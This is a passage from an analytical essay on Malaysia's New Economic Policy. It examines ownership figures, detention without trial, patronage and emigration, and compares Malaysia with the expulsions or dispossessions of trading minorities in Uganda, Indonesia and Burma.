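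Leaving out the government's own shares inflates the foreign percentage. In the official tables, foreign ownership was back at 45 per cent in 2015. Lee suspects that the government can report such a figure calmly because it knows how much of the economy the state controls. He does not think the alternative estimates refute the official ones, but he wants the government to publish a fuller account that includes its own shares. He also notes that individual Bumiputera owned 14.2 per cent in 1990, including their units in the state-run trusts, well above the 7.4 per cent planned for them. Only the trust agencies' own holdings fell short, partly because the state had transferred so many of their shares to the unit trusts.

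The official Bumiputera share has barely changed since the NEP ended. It was 17.2 per cent in 2019, according to The Star's *Govt to clarify proposal on sale of Bumiputra shares* (2021). The economy minister, Rafizi Ramli, put it at about 18 per cent in 2024, according to Newswav's *Racially inclusive, ten-year plan to empower Bumiputera to be launched in June*.

### Whether growth can compensate those left out

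In 1976, Lee San Choon welcomed the renewed pledge against losses and told the MCA that it need not fear for the pledge if the economy met its growth targets. According to EHM's history of the policy, by Lee Hwok-Aun, the assumption behind this was that growth would create so many new opportunities that nobody would have to redistribute the old ones.

One objection is that new opportunities also have value to the people excluded from them. Suppose a growing town needs 100 more buses, and the government reserves 60 of the new licences for Bumiputera. Existing Chinese operators keep their licences, but a Chinese Malaysian who hoped to start a bus company can compete for only 40 of the new ones instead of all 100. This is a loss if one compares her position with what she could have had under equal rules, but not if one compares it with what she had last year.

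The ownership figures give a rough idea of the sums involved. Between 1970 and 1990 Malaysians added RM78.9 billion to their shareholdings. Non-Bumiputera held 94 per cent of Malaysian-owned shares in 1970 but received 74 per cent of the increase. If they had received 94 per cent of it, they would have ended up with about RM15.7 billion more.

This is not a reliable estimate of what the NEP cost them, because without the policy foreigners might have kept many of the companies that Malaysians acquired. A Malay could also reply that the 94 per cent resulted from colonial rule and gave nobody a claim to the same proportion of future growth. Bumiputera made up more than half of the workforce but received only 26 per cent of the increase, which was less than a share proportional to their numbers.

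Totals for whole ethnic groups also hide the fact that the people who gained from growth were often not the people who lost from the quotas. Few Malaysians of any group owned a significant number of shares. A rise in the value of a Chinese tycoon's companies did not help a Chinese student whom the universities had turned away. Growth could compensate her only if it raised her own family's income enough, for example to pay for a university abroad.

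Growth made the policy easier to live with. Jomo credits it with reducing resentment between the groups, and Chinese household incomes rose along with everyone else's. But Lee Hwok-Aun thinks that instead of promising that nobody would feel deprived, the government should have promised to minimize exclusion and give everyone a fair opportunity. Rejected students could have appealed to that promise as easily as shareholders could.

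## The view that coercion and patronage, not agreement, kept the arrangement in place

Economic growth made the NEP easier to live with, but critics argue that Chinese Malaysians never had a real chance to refuse it. On this view, the government did not need a bargain because it could prosecute people who challenged Malay preferences, detain opponents without trial, and buy the loyalty of influential Malays and Chinese with contracts, licences and state companies. Everyone else had to put up with the policy or leave the country.

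Lee Hwok-Aun's work generally stresses compromise, but *Majority Affirmative Action in Malaysia* (Lee 2017) supports part of this argument. The constitution says that the proportion of places reserved for Bumiputera should be "reasonable". Yet someone who loses a university place or a licence because of this reservation has no legal means of contesting the decision.

### Sedition and detention without trial

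The government enforced the ban on questioning the Malays' special position through the Sedition Act, a 1948 British colonial law. The ban applied even to speeches in Parliament. Malaysians could still criticise how officials carried out the preferences, as Lim Kit Siang did in 1971, but anyone who called for abolishing them risked prosecution. An MCA politician could therefore ask ministers to exempt more small manufacturers from the share rules, but could not safely campaign against Article 153.

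The Internal Security Act of 1960, which Parliament passed to deal with the remnants of the communist guerrillas, gave the government harsher powers. The police could arrest people without a warrant and hold them for up to 60 days, mostly in solitary confinement. The home minister could then order their detention for two years without trial, and renew the order as often as he liked. Amnesty International's *Human Rights Undermined* (1999) counts 1,119 detainees in the 1960s and 1,713 in the 1970s. Amnesty's delegates found that interrogators regularly ill-treated detainees, sometimes badly enough to amount to torture.

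In 1971 Parliament extended the Act to people who threatened essential services or the country's "economic life". The government used this wording in 1979 to detain 22 airline trade unionists after a pay dispute, and officials threatened to use it against share traders during the 1997 financial crisis. Many Chinese manufacturers quietly put off building factories, but business owners had reason to be careful about organising protests.

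Some of the best-known detainees were Malays who accused the government of neglecting the Malay poor. In 1974 the police arrested more than a thousand students who were demonstrating in support of evicted Malay squatters and poor farmers in the northern district of Baling. The government also used the Internal Security Act to detain the anthropologist Syed Husin Ali for six years and Anwar Ibrahim, the leader of a Muslim youth movement, for 22 months. These arrests suggest that the Act protected UMNO's leaders from rivals in every ethnic group, not just Malays from Chinese.

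### Operasi Lalang

On 27 October 1987 the police began a wave of arrests called Operasi Lalang. The government said it was preventing racial violence, but Mahathir also had a personal reason to want his opponents out of the way. In April he had only narrowly beaten Tengku Razaleigh Hamzah for the leadership of UMNO, and Razaleigh's supporters had asked the courts to annul the result.

Amnesty International puts the number of detainees at 106. They included Lim Kit Siang and eight other members of Parliament from the Democratic Action Party, 15 members of the Islamic party PAS, campaigners for Chinese-language education, trade unionists, Islamic teachers and Christian church workers. The government also withdrew the licences of three newspapers, one each in English, Chinese and Malay, and restored them about five months later, according to Malaysiakini's *Ops Lalang*.

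A month after the arrests began, the International Commission of Jurists called on the government to try or release the 91 people still in detention. The Commission agreed with the chairman of Malaysia's Bar Council, who opposed the arrests although he accepted that some detainees had been "voicing extremist views".

The police also arrested 16 members of the ruling coalition, but none of them received a two-year detention order, while at least 40 other detainees did. Lim Kit Siang and his son, Lim Guan Eng, were the last to go free, in April 1989. Chinese politicians could conclude that complaining was much safer inside the coalition than outside it. This may help explain why the MCA stayed in the coalition after losing most of its influence over economic policy.

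The courts offered little protection because they would not examine the minister's reasons for a detention unless the detainee could prove bad faith. In October 1988 a judge freed one of the Lalang detainees, a man accused of spreading Christianity among Malays, because the constitution protected his freedom of religion. The following year Parliament limited judges to reviewing the procedure the minister had followed. It did not repeal the Internal Security Act until 2012, and other laws still allow detention without trial.

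The arrests show that the government would jail peaceful opponents, but they came sixteen years after the NEP began. In the early 1980s Mahathir's government released detainees, at least 168 by 1982, and Chinese Malaysians did not rise up against the policy then either. The number of prisoners is a poor measure of fear, since a few arrests can silence many others. Still, the Democratic Action Party contested elections and won seats throughout the period, which it could not have done under a government that relied on force alone.

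### Privatisation and political connections

The government also gave influential people a reason to support the NEP by providing what economists call rents, meaning income that comes from a political favour or a restricted licence rather than from producing something. In the 1970s the state mostly bought companies and ran them through its own agencies, but after Mahathir became prime minister in 1981 it began to concentrate wealth in selected individuals. According to Gomez, Mahathir justified this by saying that no Malay controlled a large company after ten years of the NEP. Mahathir believed Malays would be equal only when there were as many Malay millionaires as Chinese ones.

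Privatisation let him create such millionaires quickly. From the mid-1980s the government sold off state businesses, and according to Jomo, its leaders largely decided for themselves who would get them. State-owned banks then lent the chosen buyers large sums for the purchases. The buyers used holding companies to build business empires, and were supposed to help smaller Malay firms with subcontracts and joint ventures.

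A hypothetical example shows why these deals were so attractive. Suppose a minister sells a state company worth RM100 million to a businessman for RM60 million. The businessman puts in RM6 million of his own money and borrows the other RM54 million from a state-owned bank. If the company keeps its value, his stake is worth RM46 million. If its value falls to RM40 million and he stops repaying the loan, he loses his RM6 million and the bank loses RM14 million. But the government might rescue him by buying the company back for RM60 million, which is RM20 million more than it is now worth. He could then repay the bank and recover his own money, and taxpayers would bear the whole loss.

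After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the government rescued several such businessmen by taking back their heavily indebted companies. Jomo finds that the rescues were selective, which made political connections even more valuable.

The favours also bound UMNO together. Ministers needed the support of the party's division and branch leaders to stay in office, and rewarded those leaders with business opportunities. Many people came to see party membership as a way to get rich quickly, and competed harder for party posts. In June 1998, when Anwar Ibrahim's supporters in UMNO accused the leadership of cronyism, Mahathir published a list of hundreds of party members, including some of the accusers, who had received shares or privatisation projects.

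Businesses in turn funded politicians. Before the NEP, the wealthy Chinese businessmen who led the MCA had paid for the Alliance's election campaigns to protect their interests. Later UMNO could turn to its own businessmen for money. Gomez writes that under Najib Razak, prime minister from 2009 to 2018, the government sold assets such as power plants to private firms in return for political funding. In 2015 it emerged that RM2.6 billion had gone into Najib's personal bank account, allegedly from the state investment fund 1MDB. Najib said it was a donation from the Middle East for the 2013 election campaign.

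Patrons who lost power could no longer protect their clients. After UMNO's leaders drove out Razaleigh in 1987 and Anwar in 1998, most of the businesspeople allied with them lost control of their assets to state-linked companies. Those who lost assets included both Bumiputera and non-Bumiputera owners. By the 1990s, a Malay tycoon on the losing side of a quarrel in UMNO may have had less secure property than a Chinese shopkeeper with no political connections.

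Ordinary Malays often gained little from the programmes carried out in their name. In 2009 Najib disclosed that Bumiputera had received RM54 billion worth of shares since 1971 but still held only RM2 billion of them. Gomez notes that much of the rest of the money went into other assets, such as property, so it was not necessarily lost. But the people who received the shares kept the profits from selling them. Jomo also quotes the government's own figures for the late 1980s, which show that only about 40 per cent of the money for eradicating poverty went directly to the poor.

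Mahathir admitted before he retired in 2003 that patronage had failed to produce capable Malay business leaders. In 2018 no private Bumiputera owner controlled any of the twenty largest companies on the stock exchange. Chinese Malaysians controlled seven of the twenty, and the state controlled eight of the ten largest.

### Why a government that could coerce held back

Coercion can explain why Chinese Malaysians did not resist the NEP, but not why the government did not take more from them. If anything, it makes the government's restraint harder to understand, because property is easier to seize from owners who cannot protest.

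Patronage helps explain why leaders did not expropriate Chinese firms. A politician who controls licences and contracts can reward supporters every year, but only if somebody can carry out the work. In many trades that was a Chinese firm, often operating behind a Malay partner in an "Ali-Baba" arrangement. Expropriation would have ruined many of these firms, as the economic explanation also holds, and removed the wealthy Chinese businessmen who depended on the leaders' favour. In the economic explanation leaders held back to protect the country's growth, whereas in this one they were protecting their own income.

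However, only a minority of Chinese businesses had anything to offer a minister. Most small shops and workshops had no patron in UMNO, yet their owners also kept their property. Patronage therefore explains the alliance between politicians and tycoons better than it explains why small owners were not dispossessed.

### Emigration

Critics also describe emigration as a slow substitute for expulsion. If a government closes enough opportunities to a minority, people who can find a better life elsewhere will leave without being forced.

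The World Bank (2011) estimated that 1 million Malaysian-born people lived abroad in 2010, about a third of them highly skilled. The World Bank's *Whither Malaysia's brain drain?* describes the 1 million figure as conservative and warns that the migration data are poor. Foo (2011), in *Quantifying the Malaysian Brain Drain and an Investigation of its Key Determinants*, puts the number of skilled emigrants aged 25 or over at between 214,000 and 455,000, depending on the assumptions. Estimates this far apart give only a rough idea of how much talent Malaysia has lost.

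The evidence about why people left is weaker still. Most of it comes from an online survey that the World Bank conducted with Harvard's Kennedy School in February 2011. Career prospects were chosen by 66 per cent of respondents, social injustice by 60 per cent and pay by 54 per cent, although Asrul Hadi Abdullah Sani (2011) reported the results under a headline that called social injustice the "main cause" of the brain drain. Those who chose social injustice complained in particular about unequal access to scholarships and higher education.

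Foo, who was at the Kennedy School, describes what is almost certainly the same survey. He sent it through his own network of Malaysian migrants and received 194 replies. More than half of the respondents were students, and 45 per cent were aged 20 to 24, which means that this group were small children at most when the NEP ended. Foo says that the respondents do not represent all emigrants. Each person chose three reasons from a list of eight, so about 38 per cent would have chosen each reason if they had picked at random. Social injustice mattered to these respondents, but their answers are poor evidence about why people left in the 1970s and 1980s.

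Chinese Malaysians made up 81 per cent of the respondents. Foo cites some evidence that their share of all emigrants is similar, which would be more than three times their share of Malaysia's population. This imbalance fits the claim that ethnic preferences pushed people out. But Chinese Malaysians were also more likely to live in cities and to have relatives abroad, and many could move easily to mainly Chinese Singapore.

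Comparisons with other countries do not establish how much the NEP contributed to skilled emigration. About 10.5 per cent of skilled Malaysians had emigrated to rich countries by 2000, roughly twice the world average and far above Indonesia's 2.9 per cent. Yet the figure for Singapore, which had no comparable preferences for its majority, was 14.5 per cent. Foo compared 67 destination countries and found that skilled Malaysians were more likely to move to those that were rich, close and English-speaking. But because everyone in the data came from Malaysia, the comparison cannot show how much the NEP influenced their decision to leave.

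For many people the two influences were probably inseparable. Singapore offered talented Malaysian students full scholarships and good careers. A Chinese student who accepted a scholarship might have stayed in Malaysia if its government had made a similar offer, but might also have left anyway for the higher salary.

Newer figures suggest that emigration has continued without accelerating much. Gomez cites a count of 1.7 million Malaysians working abroad in 2021, 54 per cent of them in Singapore. The apparent increase since 2010 is probably due mostly to different ways of counting. Khor, in *Brain drain*, finds that emigrants were 5.6 per cent of the population in 2010, which would be about 1.5 million people, and 5.7 per cent in 2020. AsiaNews' *Malaysian 'brain drain' to Singapore worsens* cites an official Malaysian study of 2022 data, which found that only 38 per cent of Malaysians living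 in Singapore were there for work. The others had gone to study, do research or join a spouse.

Unlike people who are expelled, these emigrants chose when to leave, could sell their homes first and could return. Some still felt rejected. One of Foo's respondents, who wanted to come back and contribute, wrote, "I often feel that I am not wanted."

### The falling Chinese share of the population

The Chinese share of Malaysia's population fell from at least 34 per cent at independence to about 25 per cent by 2017, when Bumiputera made up about 67 per cent. Differences in family size probably account for most of this fall, though people sometimes treat it as a measure of how many Chinese Malaysians the NEP drove away.

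By a rough calculation, emigration explains 2 or 3 points of a fall of at least 9 points in the Chinese share of the population. Malaysia had about 27.5 million people in 2010. If a quarter were Chinese, the return of all 1 million emigrants, 81 per cent of them Chinese, would raise the Chinese share from 25 to 27 per cent. With 1.7 million emigrants, it would rise to 28 per cent. The calculation leaves out children born abroad, who would add to the effect, but includes people who would have emigrated without the NEP.

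Birth rates had a larger effect. Jomo reports that at the end of the 1980s Malay women were having about twice as many children as Chinese women. If 60 per cent of a country's parents belong to a group that has twice as many children per family as everyone else, that group will have 120 children for every 40 born to others. It will then make up 75 per cent of the next generation, even if nobody emigrates.

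The NEP may also have led some Chinese Malaysians to have fewer children because they expected to pay for a foreign university. But urban families with higher incomes tend to be smaller in most countries, and Chinese Malaysians were already more urban and better off before the NEP began.

Whatever its cause, the decline gradually weakened the Chinese parties. Every year Chinese voters made up a smaller share of the electorate, so UMNO had less to gain from concessions to them.

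### What ordinary Malays gained and Chinese Malaysians kept

Defenders of the NEP reply that the critics focus too much on tycoons. Far more Malays benefited from schools, universities and public jobs than from privatisation. Jomo's employment figures show how widely these benefits spread. The table gives the percentage of each type of job held by Bumiputera.

| Type of job | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
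| Professional and technical | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| Administrative and managerial | 24.1 | 37.0 |
| Clerical | 35.4 | 56.8 |
| Sales | 26.7 | 37.3 |
| Agricultural | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| All jobs | 51.8 | 51.5 |

Bumiputera workers moved out of farming and into better-paid work. Their share of all jobs hardly changed, so faster population growth does not fully explain their gains in offices and professions. Professional and technical jobs include teaching and nursing, where many Malays already worked, so the figures somewhat overstate the change at the top. Malays would also have entered many of these jobs without preferences as the country grew richer. But a policy that enriched only a small elite would not have produced such a broad shift.

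Many members of the new middle class benefited from the NEP without becoming clients of UMNO, the party that ran it. Gomez argues that government investment in schooling for poor children helped create an independent Malay middle class, and finds that many of its urban members supported the opposition in the 1999, 2008 and 2013 elections.

Chinese Malaysians kept their citizenship, their votes, most of their businesses and Chinese-language schools. Lee describes a practical bargain in which the government concentrated Bumiputera preferences in public universities, public jobs and public contracts, and interfered less with private employers and private colleges. Critics can answer that people do not consent to a policy merely because it leaves them with something to lose. But votes and private wealth gave Chinese Malaysians some ability to defend themselves, and a government that ruled purely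 by force would have had little reason to let them keep either.

These votes helped remove UMNO from power in 2018. The winning coalition included the Democratic Action Party, and Lim Guan Eng, one of the last two Lalang detainees released, became finance minister. He was the first Chinese Malaysian in the post since Tan Siew Sin resigned in 1974. Parliament had already repealed the Internal Security Act. Yet within months the new government promised to keep helping Bumiputera as a group, because it had little support among rural Malays and wanted more. Fear of arrest may have protected the preferences in the 1970s and 1980s, but by 2018 the votes of the Malay majority were enough to keep them in place.

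## Countries that expelled or dispossessed a trading minority

In many countries that became independent after 1945, a minority ran most of the trade while the majority had recently gained political power. Some of their governments, including those of Uganda, Indonesia and Burma, seized the minority's property or drove its members out. Comparing these three countries with Malaysia provides a rough test of the four explanations for Malaysia's restraint.

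### Amy Chua's argument

The law professor Amy Chua made the best-known general argument about such countries in her book *World on Fire* (2003), which Chua (2014) condensed in the essay *A world on the edge*. She defines a "market-dominant minority" as an ethnic group that, for whatever reason, tends to dominate the economy under market conditions. She argues that in a poor country with such a minority, free markets enrich the minority while elections give power to the majority, and politicians can win votes by blaming the minority for the majority's poverty. Chua describes three possible results. The government may confiscate the minority's property, a ruler may suspend democracy and protect the minority in return for a share of its profits, or the majority may try to kill the minority or drive it out.

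The fear that poor voters will rob the rich is old. Chua (2000), in *The Paradox of Free Market Democracy*, quotes Adam Smith, James Madison and Lord Macaulay, who all expected something like it. In her view, today's rich countries avoided it partly by redistributing enough to buy off poorer voters, and partly through constitutional limits and long delays in extending the vote. It also helped that many poor people believed they could become rich themselves, which is harder to believe when nearly all the rich belong to another ethnic group.

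Chua treats the NEP as the leading example of a government intervening in markets to reduce the danger. She finds its results impressive in many respects, especially the growth of a Malay middle class. She also quotes Mahathir's argument that a few Malay tycoons were essential to Malay pride, because poor Malays could then see that they did not work only for rich non-Malays. But she thinks few countries are prosperous enough to copy the policy, and warns that it could make ethnic tensions worse if partisan leaders ran it. She notes that Robert Mugabe doubtless saw his seizure of white farms in Zimbabwe as a similar policy.

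Malaysia's government restrained democracy as well as markets, most obviously by banning debate on the Malays' special position. Hassan (2010), in *Democracy, Free Markets and Ethnic Conflict in East Asia*, broadly accepts Chua's argument for South-East Asia but gives more credit to the country's political arrangements, including shared cabinets, citizenship for all groups and strict sedition laws.

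Statistical evidence for Chua's argument is mixed. In *World on Fire?*, Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin (2007) used data on 107 countries from 1984 to 2003 to test whether violence increased as a country became more democratic and more open to the world economy, and whether a market-dominant minority made this worse. They found this effect in sub-Saharan Africa but not worldwide. This is evidence against a general rule, but they measured violence, so it is weak evidence about quiet confiscation. A country that had prevented riots with a policy like the NEP would also count against Chua in their data, although she would see it as a success.

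Other critics doubt that resentment of wealth explains much ethnic violence. *The Ethnic Question in Law and Development* (Cao, 2004) cites the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who found that business rivals often dislike trading minorities but saw little sign that hostility from customers or workers played a significant part in ethnic conflict. Cao also argues that the NEP punished Chinese Malaysians for working hard and turned Malays into investors rather than entrepreneurs.

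### Uganda in 1972

Britain brought 32,000 Indian labourers to East Africa in the 1890s to build railways. Most went home, but traders and their families followed. *The new position of East Africa's Asians* (Tandon and Raphael, 1984) describes how colonial law then kept Africans out of the more profitable trades. In Uganda, for example, Africans could not own cotton gins, and the law discouraged banks from lending to them. An aspiring African businessman led a Ugandan boycott of Asian shops in 1959, and Africans like him took over many of the small trading centres. This fits Horowitz's point about business rivals.

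The 1969 census counted 74,308 Asians in Uganda, less than 1 per cent of the population. About a third, 25,657, were citizens. Another 12,000 had applied for citizenship, but the government had stopped processing their applications. Many others held British passports. President Milton Obote required non-citizens to get work permits and trading licences, and in May 1970 he announced that the state would take a 60 per cent stake in the most important companies. According to Carleton University's *The Expulsion of the South Asian Community in Uganda*, more than 24,000 Asians left between 1969 and 1971, which would have left about 50,000.

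General Idi Amin overthrew Obote in January 1971. On 4 August 1972 he gave Uganda's Asians ninety days to leave. After students protested, he said the order applied only to non-citizens, but nearly 20,000 of those who had to leave were Ugandan citizens. The political scientist Meghan Garrity reports in Good Authority (2022) that each person could take only $120 and 220 kilograms of belongings. About 1,500 Asians remained at the deadline.

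Amin accused the Asians of sabotaging the economy, in particular by smuggling money abroad. Tandon and Raphael accept that wealthy Asians smuggled money out, but blame their insecurity. Each new threat gave Asians another reason to move their savings abroad, and Amin treated the missing money as proof of disloyalty.

Amin had little reason to think about the long term. He had been in power for only eighteen months, depended on the army, and faced armed exiles in Tanzania, who invaded that September. Garrity finds that the expulsion was popular, but that Amin's military allies took the Asians' property and most poor Ugandans gained nothing. In the invented example comparing seizure with gradual taking, a sufficiently impatient government also did better by seizing everything.

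Uganda's economy had been growing quickly before Amin's "Economic War", as *Disciplining Citizens and Commodities* notes, but shortages and inflation followed. Gross domestic product fell by 5 per cent between 1972 and 1975, according to Aliran's *Idi Amin's expulsion of Asians in 1972 devastated Uganda's economy*. The population was growing by almost 3 per cent a year, so income per person fell by about an eighth. Daily Monitor's *Aftermath of the Asian expulsion on Uganda's economy* reports that proceeds from manufacturing dropped from 740 million shillings in 1972 to 254 million in 1979.

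The expulsion was not the only cause of Uganda's economic decline, since Amin also misgoverned in other ways and world oil prices jumped in 1973. The Daily Monitor's *Asian expulsion plunges economy into a tailspin* argues that Uganda would have suffered from Africa's debt crisis even if the Asians had stayed. That may be true of the 1980s, but output had already fallen every year from 1972 to 1976. The Economist's *From Kampala to the Cabinet Room* repeats the claim that Asians paid about 90 per cent of Uganda's taxes. That figure is probably too high, because the state also took much of its money from African farmers.

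Kenya and Tanzania had similar Asian minorities, no more than about 2 per cent of the population, and neither ordered a mass expulsion. Kenya required non-citizens to have work permits and restricted where they could trade. Tanzania nationalised banks and wholesale trade, and in 1971 took over the more valuable rented buildings. By Tandon and Raphael's figures, each country's Asian population fell by about two-fifths in the decade or so after independence. Uganda's had fallen by about a third even before Amin's order, so gradual pressure drove out many Asians in all three countries.

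Awaaz Magazine's *Far From Thought* reports that Kenya's President Jomo Kenyatta responded to events in Uganda by telling a cheering crowd that if Kenya's Asians did not know how to pack, "we will help them to pack". Kenyatta did not carry out the threat.

### Indonesia in 1959 and 1960

Chinese Indonesians were about 3 per cent of the population. In 1950, soon after independence from the Netherlands, the government introduced the Benteng programme, which was similar to part of the NEP. It reserved import licences for indigenous Indonesians so that they could build businesses. Many sold their licences to Chinese traders or let the traders use their names, and the government ended the programme in 1957. In December that year, Indonesians began taking over Dutch companies, which the government then nationalised.

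In November 1959 the Indonesian government banned foreign nationals from rural retail trade from 1 January 1960. Nearly all of the shopkeepers affected were Chinese. In West Java the army forced foreign Chinese to leave the villages as well as close their shops. China sent ships, and more than 100,000 people left Indonesia in 1960, perhaps one in twenty-five of the country's Chinese population.

The ban applied only to foreigners, but it was often unclear who counted as one. Many people born in Indonesia were citizens of both Indonesia and China. In 1955 the two governments agreed to make them choose one citizenship, but the treaty did not take effect until 20 January 1960, almost three weeks after the ban. Many families were still waiting to settle their nationality when rural traders without Indonesian citizenship had to close their shops.

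Chinese Indonesians had few political allies. Their main organisation, Baperki, had won only one seat in the 1955 election. The Communist Party opposed the ban, but the army supported it. President Sukarno, in office since 1945, had ended parliamentary government in July 1959 and did not have to worry about the next election, but he needed to keep the support of both the army and the Communists, who were rivals.

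Chua argues in *Global Capitalism and Nationalist Backlash* that Sukarno's nationalisations were more nationalist than socialist. Sukarno wanted to transfer businesses from the Dutch and the Chinese to indigenous Indonesians, and he left private property and most of the market economy in place. His aim was therefore closer to the NEP's than if he had attacked capitalism in general.

The rural ban disrupted the trade that brought goods to villages and took crops to market. By 1965 prices were rising by more than 600 per cent a year, but mainly because the government was printing money to cover its deficits. The ban also failed to end Chinese leadership in business. General Suharto, who replaced Sukarno in the late 1960s, went into partnership with a few Chinese tycoons. Hassan cites an estimate that Chinese Indonesians owned 70 per cent of the private economy in 1998. Such figures may exaggerate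 their wealth. Chua cites a survey that found a similar share in 1991, 73 per cent, but it covered only companies listed on the stock exchange.

### Burma in the 1960s

Britain governed Burma as a province of India until 1937, and many Indians moved there as labourers, clerks, traders and moneylenders. In the depression of the 1930s, many Burmese farmers could not repay their loans and lost their land to moneylenders from southern India. By the end of the decade, these lenders owned about a quarter of the rice land in the main growing districts. About half a million Indians fled the Japanese invasion in 1942, and many never returned.

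General Ne Win seized power in Burma in 1962 and soon began to nationalise banks, trade and shops. Chua counts more than 15,000 enterprises nationalised over the next two decades. Many belonged to Indian families who had lived there for generations, and she reports intense violence against Indians at the same time. The usual estimate is that about 300,000 Indians left during the 1960s. Tandon and Raphael give a figure of 272,000 still in Burma in 1970. Judging by these two figures, Indians made up about 2.5 per cent of the population before the exodus.

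Only 7,200 of the 300,000 to 400,000 Indians in Burma had accepted local citizenship by 1980, according to Indian government figures that Tandon and Raphael reproduce. In Malaysia, 84 per cent of Indians had done so. Both countries had been British colonies with many Indian immigrants, so the difference probably owes much to how easily each government granted citizenship after independence.

After the coup, Indians had no effective vote and no partner in government. The state also took over foreign banks and the British-owned oil company, which gave it foreign capital to redistribute, but it still did not spare the Indian traders.

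Ne Win ruled Burma until 1988. He could not have known in 1962 that he would last that long, but he had no organised rival and more reason than Amin to think about the long term. His government believed that the state should run the economy, and apparently expected its managers to do better than they did. In the invented example, even a patient ruler will choose seizure if he badly underestimates how much the seized firms will lose.

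Before the Second World War, Burma exported more rice than any other country. In 1987 the United Nations classed it as one of the world's least developed countries. The loss of Indian traders only partly explains this decline, because the government also nationalised Burmese-owned businesses and isolated the country from foreign trade. Since Burmese owners lost their businesses too, Burma is a weaker example than Indonesia of a campaign against a minority.

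### The cases compared

The table compares the four countries at the time their governments acted.

| | Malaysia, from 1969 | Uganda, 1972 | Indonesia, 1959–60 | Burma, 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's share of the population | Over a third of the peninsula | Under 1% | About 3% | About 2.5% |
| Citizenship | Mostly citizens | About a third were citizens in 1969 | Many foreign or with unsettled nationality | Very few citizens |
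| Votes and political partners | Parties in the ruling coalition | None after the 1971 coup | One seat in 1955; parliamentary rule ended in 1959 | None after the 1962 coup |
| Foreign capital | Over 60% of company shares; the state bought large companies | British banks and companies; state stakes announced in 1970 | Dutch companies, already seized | British and other companies, also taken over |
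| Ruler's position | Party in power since independence | New military ruler, facing armed exiles | President since 1945, balancing army and Communists | Military ruler with no organised rival |
| Economic result | Fast growth, with a recession in the mid-1980s | Falling output and shortages | Disrupted rural trade; very high inflation by 1965 | Long stagnation |

Malaysia was the only one of the four where the minority was large, mostly had citizenship and had a party in the governing coalition. This supports the view that a bargain between ethnic parties protected Chinese property, but the three conditions are hard to separate. The MCA was useful to UMNO because many Chinese Malaysians could vote, and they could vote because they were citizens. If they had made up only 1 per cent of the population, the same rights would have given them few votes to offer.

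Like Malaysians, Ugandans, Indonesians and Burmese relied on minority traders for everyday goods and credit, yet their rulers dispossessed those traders. Economic dependence can therefore explain Malaysia's restraint only if the government also understood what it would lose and cared about it. Malaysia had experienced planners who wanted private investment, and its leaders expected to face voters again, whereas Amin in Uganda had neither constraint.

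The poor results in Uganda support one part of the economic explanation, the claim that a state loses much of a trading business's value by seizing it. Awaaz Magazine's *Fifty Years after the Uganda Asian Expulsion, a New 'Invisible' Crop Rises* makes a similar point about finance. Amin's men could take over an Asian bank's building, but the country lost much of the capital that had kept businesses running.

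All four countries had foreign owners, so that alone cannot explain Malaysia's restraint. In Indonesia, Sukarno nationalised Dutch companies and still banned Chinese shopkeepers from the villages. Unlike the others, Malaysia had the money to buy large foreign companies, and Bumiputera savers who could hold shares in them through unit trusts. Growth was not enough to protect a minority either, since Uganda's economy had grown quickly in the 1960s. But Malaysia's economy kept growing after redistribution began, which made it easier for the government to keep its promises to owners.

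All four governments could also silence opponents, so coercion cannot explain why only Malaysia's did not expel or dispossess its trading minority. Patronage may explain more, because UMNO's politicians could profit every year from businesses that Chinese Malaysians continued to run, while Amin's soldiers took what they could at once. In Indonesia, Sukarno attacked Chinese traders and Suharto later chose partnership with rich Chinese businessmen, although both men ruled without free elections.

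The three cases also fit Chua's argument less well than they appear to. Amin, Sukarno and Ne Win all acted after parliamentary government had ended, and none was an elected leader keeping a promise to a majority of voters. A dictator may still want popularity, though, as Amin did.

Garrity's data on 139 mass expulsions between 1900 and 2020 are more helpful than three examples. She counts a case when a government removes an ethnic group as a whole, without judging individuals, and refuses to let them return. Governments that mixed democratic and authoritarian features, as Malaysia's did, carried out 46 per cent of these expulsions, dictatorships 37 per cent and democracies 17 per cent. The figures do not show which kind of government was most likely to expel people, because they do not account for how many governments of each kind there were. But they give no reason to think that Malaysia's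 mixture of elections and repression was unusually safe for a minority.

Comparing four countries can disprove simple claims, such as the idea that no government will attack traders it depends on, but it cannot show how much each of Malaysia's advantages mattered. Even if each of the first five rows of the table had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and these countries cover at most four. The choice of countries can also mislead, because Uganda, Indonesia and Burma were included for having dispossessed a minority. In Kenya, a small minority came under heavy pressure, but the government never ordered a mass expulsion.

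### The size of the minority

The size of the Chinese population made expulsion far harder in Malaysia than in Uganda. In 1970 just over 3 million Chinese people lived on the peninsula. Amin expelled about 50,000 Asians from Uganda in ninety days. At that rate, Malaysia would have needed about fifteen years to expel its Chinese population, and it would have lost many of its shops, mines, workshops and skilled workers.

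Chinese Malaysians also had nowhere obvious to go. Tandon and Raphael contrast them with East African Asians who held British passports. Britain did not want these passport holders, but it could not permanently refuse its own citizens. China sent ships to collect ethnic Chinese from Indonesia, and India took in Indian refugees from Burma. But Malaysia had no diplomatic relations with China until 1974, and neighbouring Singapore had only about 2 million people.

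An attempt to expel Chinese Malaysians, who made up a third of the peninsula's population, could have started a civil war. Chinese residents of Kuala Lumpur had fought back in May 1969. The Chinese guerrillas who had fought the British still had bases near the Thai border and would probably have found many new recruits. UMNO's leaders could see this risk even if they were not generous or especially interested in investment.

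But a large population does not always protect a minority. After the Second World War, Czechoslovakia expelled some 3 million Germans, who had been more than a fifth of its population. The circumstances were exceptional, since Germany had just lost the war and the victors approved the transfer. In Rwanda, where Tutsi were about 14 per cent of the population by Chua's figure, the government and its supporters killed some 800,000 people in 1994. A large minority can seem more threatening to the majority than a small one, especially during a war.

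The size of the Chinese minority also does less to explain why Malaysia avoided partial dispossession. Expelling 3 million people would have been difficult, but the government could have confiscated the twenty largest Chinese companies without expelling anyone. Chinese voters, the effect on other investors and the risk of riots gave it reasons not to.

A small minority's safety can depend on who rules. Chinese Indonesians were about 3 per cent of the population under both Sukarno, whose government closed their village shops, and Suharto, who did business with their richest families. As Suharto's rule collapsed in May 1998, mobs looted and burned hundreds of Chinese shops and homes in Jakarta.

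## What happened to poverty, income gaps and ethnic violence

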